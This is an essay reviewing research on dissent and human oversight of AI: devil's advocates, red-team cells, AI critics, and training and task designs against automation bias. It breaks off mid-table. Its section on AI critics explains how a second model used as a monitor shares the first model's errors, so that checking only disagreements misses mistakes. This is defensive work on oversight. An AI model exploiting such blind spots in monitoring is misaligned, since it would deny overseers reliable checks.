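Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that role-played dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two other people also preferred a low sum. In some groups, another person, B, argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was B's true opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The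 researchers scripted B's arguments and used the same ones in both conditions, so only B's apparent sincerity differed.

When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had heard the devil's advocate mainly supported their original view, while those who had heard the sincere dissenter thought more widely. In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of them. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

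Other experiments also found benefits from real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and bringing together people with different preferences counteracted this bias better than appointing a devil's advocate. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), 135 groups chose among four job candidates, and each member had only part of the information needed to identify the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start chose correctly more often, even when nobody had initially favoured the best candidate. Disagreement apparently made them discuss the evidence more thoroughly.

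The evidence that people discount role-played dissent is good, because identical arguments had less effect when listeners thought the speaker was acting. There is less evidence that role-played dissent hardens the original view, and it comes mainly from the thoughts people listed about a case with no correct answer. If hardening were the usual result, groups with a devil's advocate should do worse than groups without one, but Schwenk found that they did better. An appointed critic seems to be better than no critic but worse than a real dissenter.

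A manager cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but can find people who already disagree. If everyone writes down their view before the discussion, the manager can ask someone who doubts the plan to argue against it.

### How a red-team cell works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* treats red teaming as rigorous analysis and challenge of an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. A red team needs a mandate setting out which plans it may examine and when, since a review after the decision is of little use. Its members need independence, which in practice means that the people whose plans they criticise do not control their promotion. They also need the original evidence, because a summary contains its author's assumptions.

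The cell then lists what has to be true for the plan to work, works out what evidence would show each assumption to be false, and looks for that evidence. A popular method is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised. The leader tells the planning team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Each member privately writes down reasons for the failure, the members take turns reading them out, and the team revises the plan. Because naming problems is part of the exercise, it no longer looks disloyal.

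In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported an experiment in which a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. This is evidence that a premortem raises people's threshold for accepting a plan, but the experiment did not test whether they lost more confidence in bad plans than in good ones.

The cell's findings should go to someone who can change the plan. In Britain, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives independent advice to the Defence Secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). Whoever receives the findings should have to reply in writing, stating which they accept, which they reject, and why, so that others can check the record later.

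Armed forces also teach these methods to people outside formal cells. The US Army began training red-team officers at Fort Leavenworth in the 2000s, with courses on critical thinking, groupthink and how other cultures see a conflict. The latest edition of the British handbook is for anyone who has to solve problems or make decisions, and it covers formal red teams in its second part but not as its central theme, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021). Kardos and Dexter's *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, a similar guide from Australia's defence researchers, draws on lessons from military and national security work. These guides pass on practitioners' experience. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned military staffs to work with or without a red team and compared their decisions, so the case for cells rests on plausible reasoning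 and individual episodes.

### Israel's review unit

The most discussed episode is a failure. After Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the 1973 war, military intelligence set up a unit to question prevailing assessments, as the Agranat Commission's inquiry had recommended. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Its head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report carried in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were written and went to all the senior military and political decision-makers.

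The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* reports that senior officials ignored both documents and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. It concludes that agencies should train all their analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few appointed contrarians. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, found that junior analysts and border sentries had also raised the alarm repeatedly and been ignored. Israel failed to act on the objections it already had, and training more people to object would not obviously have changed that.

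*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) reads the same events differently. It accepts that overconfidence in technology and poor communication partly explain the surprise, but argues that political leaders also missed a chance to prevent it. A single disaster can support all these lessons but cannot show which change would have prevented it.

The unit's record also has to include its false alarms. Suppose that 5% of an agency's assessments are badly wrong (the figures here are invented). If a unit contests every wrong assessment but also 90% of the right ones, its objection raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to just 5.5%. A busy general would lose little by ignoring it. If the unit contests 80% of the wrong assessments and only 20% of the right ones, an objection raises the chance to 17%, which is worth an urgent meeting. A unit ordered always to argue the opposite is therefore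 easy to dismiss even when it is right. A unit's warnings carry more weight if it is free to report that it looked hard and found nothing wrong.

Famous intelligence failures, like crash records, also leave out the challenges that worked.

### AI systems as devil's advocates

An AI system can play devil's advocate at low cost and without the career risk a person might face. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in groups that also received AI advice. In the study, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from an AI model, and then discussed the case with the group. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on biased data, and it was right in only about 56% of the cases the groups discussed. In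 four of the five conditions, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued against either the model's prediction or the group's majority, either just at the start or throughout the discussion.

Only the version that argued against the model throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.27. With four versions tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong in about one in six experiments. More importantly, no version significantly reduced how often groups accepted wrong predictions, which is the purpose of a critic of AI advice. People in the most accurate condition also rated their own performance lowest, so an employer relying on a satisfaction survey would have dropped the best version.

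The chatbot opposed the AI model whether the model was right or wrong, so the mere fact that it objected was no sign of an error. Such a critic helps only if its arguments are noticeably weaker when the model is right, or if they prompt people to recheck the evidence. If an AI system is wrong 2% of the time, 98% of the critic's objections will be to correct answers, and people will probably soon stop reading them.

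An AI assistant whose role included selective criticism helped more groups make the right decision. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member had some private information. In two of the three conditions, an assistant built on GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group was agreeing too quickly, but it stepped in only when it rated an intervention as likely to help. It was not told which candidate was best. Without the assistant, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly. In each of the other two conditions, where it wrote either to members privately or to the whole group, 26 of 46 (57%) did.

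The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the assistant did all three jobs. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the assistant were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may come from fuller agreement among people who would have chosen well anyway. The groups were not reviewing AI advice, so the result may not apply to people who are.

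People can discount an AI critic, much as they discount a person who is only playing devil's advocate. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who was told that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. When an AI system regularly posted counterarguments, the juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 7. One junior said it helped not to be the only person who disagreed. But the counterarguments had little effect on the final decisions, which matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

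In another version, juniors could privately send objections to the AI system, which reworded and posted them as its own. The juniors felt less safe than with no AI (3.2 against 4.3 out of 7). "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The juniors' objections were sincere, but they seem to have lost force because a machine delivered them. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment shows who had influence but not whether the groups chose well.

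Disagreement among AI advisers has a similarly limited effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people saw predictions from panels of three or five AI systems. When one system dissented, people were less willing to follow the panel, whether it was right or wrong. They kept more of their own correct first answers but accepted less of the panel's correct advice, and accuracy did not necessarily improve.

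*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time and could show a separate recommendation for each type of data it used, so that people could see when these conflicted. Across all versions of the display, people rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which is weak discrimination (a d′ of about 0.3). The version shown changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they detected its mistakes. With the fullest display, people correctly accepted or rejected the advice 67% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of it.

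### Whether an AI critic makes the same mistakes

A critic that objects only when it finds a fault could avoid the flood of needless objections. It would then fail whenever it shared the first system's mistake, because the overseer would see two systems agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

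FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated and 4.2% of the time when the correlation is 0.36.

Taking the critic from another developer brings only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why, and it shows that the critic's accuracy can matter more than its origin. In the example above, lowering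 the correlation to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared false acceptances from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 5% of false claims reduces it to 2.9%.

A more accurate AI critic may also be less independent of the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A more accurate critic catches more mistakes, but those it misses are more likely to be ones the first system also makes.

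A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the share to 57%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

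Adding more models does not remove the problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put 198 difficult science questions to four models from different families. On six of them, all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Four of the six were real shared mistakes, which the paper traces to a common convention or rule of thumb. On a chemistry question, for instance, every model gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. An overseer who checked answers only when the models disagreed would not have checked any of the six.

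The human groups that gained from dissent had members who knew different things. An AI critic given only the first system's answer has little to add beyond its own training, which may be much the same as the first system's. It would probably be more useful if it had evidence the first system didn't have, such as the original records or a new measurement.

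## Teaching people about AI errors through instruction and practice

A second AI system may repeat the first one's mistakes, so overseers still have to catch some errors themselves. To prepare people for this, researchers have told them that AI makes mistakes, taught them how to check its answers, and had them practice with a system that makes errors, then shown them which ones they missed. Courses usually combine these three, but the methods' results differ enough to be worth considering separately.

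### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A warning is the simplest kind of teaching. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings with 616 people. Participants played doctors and diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. The task was easy. An AI system labelled the first 60 images, 50 of them correctly. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60–40 mixture of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI.

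In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, some read a more general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified images with the mixture the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | AI on, warned | AI on, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
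| 1 (20% error rate) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the first two experiments, the warning cut these errors by roughly half while the AI was on, with little change in how often people rejected its correct labels. People had therefore become better at telling its correct labels from its wrong ones. But this gain almost disappeared when the third experiment repeated the second with new participants. Averaging these two experiments, with more weight on the more precise result, suggests that the general warning prevents about 9 errors per 100 of these images, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 16. In the third experiment, people who sorted the images without AI misclassified only 4% of them, so most of the errors that warned people made on these images were due to the AI's bad advice.

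Two of Vicente and Matute's conclusions go further than their data. They recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was 80% correct misclassified 20% of the images, a rate between those of the other two groups, but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant. They also conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people once the AI was off, because warned people then did about as well as people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

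The bigger problem with warnings is that people often already know the AI makes mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group reported noticing errors, yet they still followed the AI when it was wrong. On average, they estimated its error rate at 19%, close to the actual 17%.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an even clearer case from the simulated flight experiments. On average, students thought the computer was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet they followed about four of its six wrong instructions. They needed to look at the accurate instruments in front of them rather than trust the computer even less.

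General knowledge of AI also seems to give little protection to people who trust a system. Pitts and colleagues found that, among the programming students who worked with a misleading chatbot, those who rated their AI literacy highly relied on the chatbot more appropriately if they had little trust in it, but not if they trusted it a lot.

### A text that made students more suspicious

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried a fuller explanation. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One, which took about four minutes to read, explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips on using it. The other was a brief general introduction.

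The 36 students in the analysis then worked on eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for four of the puzzles. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

| Group | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction (17 students) | 55.9% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
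| Full text (19 students) | 48.7% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The small drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance, but the rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Puppart and Aru did not report d′ or c, so the values in the table are rough calculations from their group averages, using the standard signal-detection formulas. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of about 1.0 to a rise of about 0.3. The text may therefore have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have made little difference. Most likely it lowered their threshold for objecting, much as course A did in the invented example of two training courses.

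Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds reading the text. This probably left fewer careless students in the taught group than in the control group, which should have made the text look more effective.

Suspicion helped students little, partly because many seem to have doubted ChatGPT's solution without finding out what was wrong with it. Across both groups, students rejected its wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times. Guessing among the four remaining options would have produced about 17 right answers.

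Some of the flaws took little maths to find. In one puzzle, four people are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's solution gave one person's age as 6. Of the 36 students, 21 accepted its answer. Another solution gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 students accepted it. A lesson on comparing each step of a solution with the question might have helped these students more than an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts text.

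Puppart and Aru blame over-reliance partly on fast thinking, because students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). But students who spent longer on its right answers also rejected more of those (0.35). This suggests that slower students were more likely to reject ChatGPT's answers whether they were right or wrong. Telling people to slow down could therefore make them reject more right answers, which was also the drawback of the text.

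At least the first two tissue experiments came out differently, perhaps because anyone who doubted the AI could check its answer by looking at the image. Resolving a doubt about a puzzle could take several minutes of reasoning. If so, warnings should work best for outputs that people can check at a glance, which are not the ones most employers worry about.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Unlike a general statement that AI can be wrong, Chiang and Yin's warning told people when to be careful. Puppart and Aru suggest that future texts also describe the tasks a system does reliably.

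### Teaching people how to check

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop, much of it practice, with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong, and discussed common faults in AI replies as a class. Small groups then worked from a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply, and rewrote the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

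Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Nobody told the pupils this. A control group that had not attended the workshop solved the same problems. The analysis covered 116 pupils, 76 from the workshop and 40 controls.

After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. A follow-up question is a mild form of challenge, so workshop pupils challenged the AI much more often in these cases. They also accepted fewer of the poor prompts (51.5% against 66.7%) and about as many of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%). Their final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

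It is less clear whether the pupils became better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues measured this ability using d′, which was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. A larger study might find that it also helped them notice poor prompts.

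Most of these results concern prompts, so they provide only limited evidence about oversight. An overseer more often has to notice a wrong answer to a good question than a fault in the question itself. The closest measure of this skill was how pupils rated the chatbot's replies. Workshop pupils distinguished more sharply between replies to good prompts and replies to poor ones. But the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they compared the ratings with the type of prompt and could not check whether each reply was correct.

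The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so one class may have had a better science teacher or more practice with chatbots. The researchers had no measure of the pupils' science ability from before the workshop. They also analysed the pupils as individuals although whole classes attended together, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

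Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which Clerc and colleagues attribute to end-of-year scheduling. If these pupils were less conscientious, their absence made the workshop look more effective. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap in follow-up questions. By a rough calculation, if the 27 had asked them only as often as the control group did, the workshop group's rate would still have been about 51%. Differences between the classes are harder to rule out as an explanation.

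The workshop may also have made objections more useful. Pupils in the control group scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, but workshop pupils did not. Workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions about poor replies also tended to write better answers, which was not the case in the control group. These are correlations, but they make sense because a question to a chatbot only helps if the person asking has some idea of what is missing.

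### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

People can still be misled by AI errors after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

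Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have lowered scores more among those who read the bad advice.

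The trial cannot show whether the course failed, because all 44 doctors had taken it and the researchers compared only good advice with bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, confirms that this was the plan from the start. Testing the course would require four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either good or flawed advice. If the errors lowered untrained doctors' scores by 28 points and trained doctors' scores by 14, the course would have halved the damage, but if they lowered both groups' scores by 14, it would have prevented none. The trial does show that doctors can complete a serious course in evaluating AI output and still be vulnerable to its errors.

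Doctors with this kind of training can also underuse good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 58 trained doctors in Pakistan. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Some of that gap may reflect the scoring, which rewarded complete lists of evidence, since fatigue doesn't shorten a language model's lists. Still, the doctors probably left some good advice unused, and a course that only made them more suspicious would have made this worse. Everyone in the trial was trained, so it didn't measure the effect of the training.

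### Practising on a system that fails

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who had documented automation bias in the simulated cockpit, also tested whether training could reduce it in people using older forms of automation. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), they found that training focused on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from the computer, but no better at noticing problems that the computer failed to flag. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

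A likely reason for the uneven result is that a wrong instruction from the computer gives people something to check. When the computer stays silent, people have to keep checking the instruments without a prompt, which makes advice to be careful hard to follow.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failure. Engineering students in Berlin ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm and diagnosed the problem when something broke. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute session how well they had detected the faults. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

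In the test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced failures in training. With 23 students in the analysis, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups had the same warning, so this is a fair test of whether experiencing failures helps more than a warning alone.

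The practised group's advantage did not last. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned group failed to notice, compared with 18% of the practised group. By then the warned group had also experienced a missed fault, which seems to have taught them about as much as the training would have.

Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch only for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study by Manzey's group in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

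The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked the aid more thoroughly on earlier faults than those who followed it. They had looked at 89% of the readings needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis, compared with 49% for the other group. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it, so a course also has to teach people how to interpret the evidence.

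*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". All findings since then are consistent with the view that training cannot eliminate the bias. But it would be too pessimistic to conclude that training has no effect, because both Skitka's group and Manzey's own found training that substantially reduced one kind of error.

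Professional experience also helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Years of reading mammograms gave the experts a better basis for disagreeing with the AI. But such experience may be a poor substitute for training on AI errors, because probably few of these radiologists had worked with an AI that misled them and later found out that it had.

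### Planted errors as practice material

The Berlin students learned from the aid's failures because they found out about them, but people reviewing AI-written text often never find out about the errors they miss. If a reviewer accepts an invented figure and no one else checks it, the reviewer learns nothing from the mistake and may even become more convinced that the AI is reliable. Trainers can provide the missing feedback by planting errors and revealing them straight away.

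For *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI, then a practice case in which they ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students became more accurate and those of 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show what effect the lecture had. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such cases with a teacher-led discussion, which would be the most valuable part for the 26 students whose rankings became less accurate.

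A practice session built on this evidence might give reviewers the source documents and ten AI-written summaries, three of which contain a planted error. Reviewers decide which summaries to send back and write down why. The trainer then shows them each error and the passage in the source that exposes it. The written reasons show whether a reviewer found the error or rejected the summary out of general unease, as many of the Estonian students seem to have done with the puzzles. The trainer should spend as much time on the sound summaries that people sent back as on the planted errors, or the session will teach reviewers to be suspicious of all summaries.

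Trainers also have to decide how many practice items should contain errors. In Berlin the aid missed a fifth of the faults in training, and practice has to make errors more common than usual or people would wait days to see one. But the workers who labelled blood cells became more likely to report cancer, both correctly and incorrectly, when more of the feedback items showed it. Reviewers who train on a set in which half the items are wrong may likewise be too quick to flag errors when they return to work. A trainer could tell people that the practice set contains far more errors than real work does, and end with a longer set in which errors are rare. None of these experiments tested that approach, so an employer who tries it should measure false alarms afterwards.

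### What lasts and what carries over

We can learn very little from these studies about how long the effects of instruction and practice last. Vicente and Matute's participants started sorting images minutes after the warning, and the Estonian students went straight from the text to the puzzles. The Berlin students trained and took the test in the same session, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. Vicente and Matute did find an improvement after they switched the AI off, but they followed it only to the end of a task that took about 15 minutes. An organisation that runs an annual course is relying on long-term effects that these trials did not measure.

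Some lessons will probably fade faster than others. A reviewer who has been warned about AI errors but finds the AI right 98% of the time learns from daily experience that checking is usually wasted effort. A routine such as opening the source for every figure depends less on how suspicious the reviewer feels, so it might last longer. But people also become lax about routines that seldom reveal an error, and only a trial that retests people months later could show which effect is stronger.

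Other evidence on whether lessons carry over to new errors is mixed. Practice on one kind of failure mostly helps with that kind. The Berlin experiments found this with missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, and students searching for rare letters improved most on the letter they had practised. However, the French pupils practised on prompts from other subjects and then behaved differently on science problems. They had learned a procedure (predict, try, judge, ask again) that does not depend on the topic. This evidence is weaker because the classes were not randomly assigned, and switching subjects may be a smaller change than switching kinds of error.

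A sensible course would therefore teach a general procedure and then have people practise it on each important type of failure in the particular system. Bahner and colleagues similarly recommended that training cover each function of an automated system and the failures that go with it. For an AI that summarises medical records, that would include omissions as well as false statements, since nothing in the summary draws attention to what it leaves out. The list of failures also has to be up to date. A new version of the model may stop inventing references and start making subtler mistakes in reasoning, and reviewers who trained on the old version will then have practised catching errors that no longer occur.

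Reminders at the moment of decision don't rely on people remembering their training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had training, so the cues improved on training alone. But the traffic light also gave doctors information about which recommendations were wrong, and the overall score does not show whether they examined the cases more carefully or deferred to the light.

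## Changing the review task so that people must judge for themselves

Even a good course leaves people free to accept the AI's answer without examining it. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the task so that reviewers cannot finish it without forming a judgement. They see deference mostly as a way of saving effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and act on that, rarely studying each recommendation and its explanation. An explanation can therefore raise their trust just by being there.

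The remedy, called a *cognitive forcing function*, comes from medicine. It is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Teaching clinicians to apply such steps in their heads has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases, but also a study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors. Building the step into the task means people don't have to remember to apply it.

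### Slowing people down

Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs:

- They answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
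- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost when people saw the suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

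Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the rest, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time and these gains and losses stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy by 4 or 5 points.

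The study is also well known for a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But when people rated whether they would like to use the system often, the forcing designs averaged 3.6 out of 5, not significantly below the 3.8 for the ordinary ones, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. The task took about 15 minutes, and people who had to wait 30 seconds for every answer at work might like the system much less.

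### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Of the three designs, answering first is the most natural for professionals, who can record their own opinion before opening the AI's, but it does not make their final judgement independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed cases alone and then again with AI advice. On average they moved about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving towards the AI's assessment is sensible when it is closer to the truth, but an employer who introduces an answer-first rule while raising the workload may lose much of the benefit.

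People can also hold on to a poor first answer, as they often did in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. The researchers also examine an alternative that avoids both problems. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. If p is each person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and all their errors are independent, the accuracy of this arrangement is:

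pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. When the AI advises a single person, the last p in the second term becomes the chance that the person rejects wrong advice, which was 80% in the ten datasets. The last p in the third term becomes the chance that the person accepts right advice, which was 34% in the same datasets.

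| Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the AI | AI advises one person | Separate judgements, second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 95% | 86% | 94% |

Keeping the judgements separate does better in both rows, but a second person has to spend time on 32% of cases in the first row and 23% in the second. In the second row it still does slightly worse than the AI alone. Real errors are less independent than the formula assumes.

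### Evidence without a verdict

Answering first is impractical when the overseer would need hours to do the work unaided. Another approach is to show the overseer the AI's research but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people fact-checking sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone averaged 75.1%.

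The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was lowest. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its work. The table shows how often they judged the sentences correctly. "Better" and "worse" mark significant differences from people who had no help.

| What people saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
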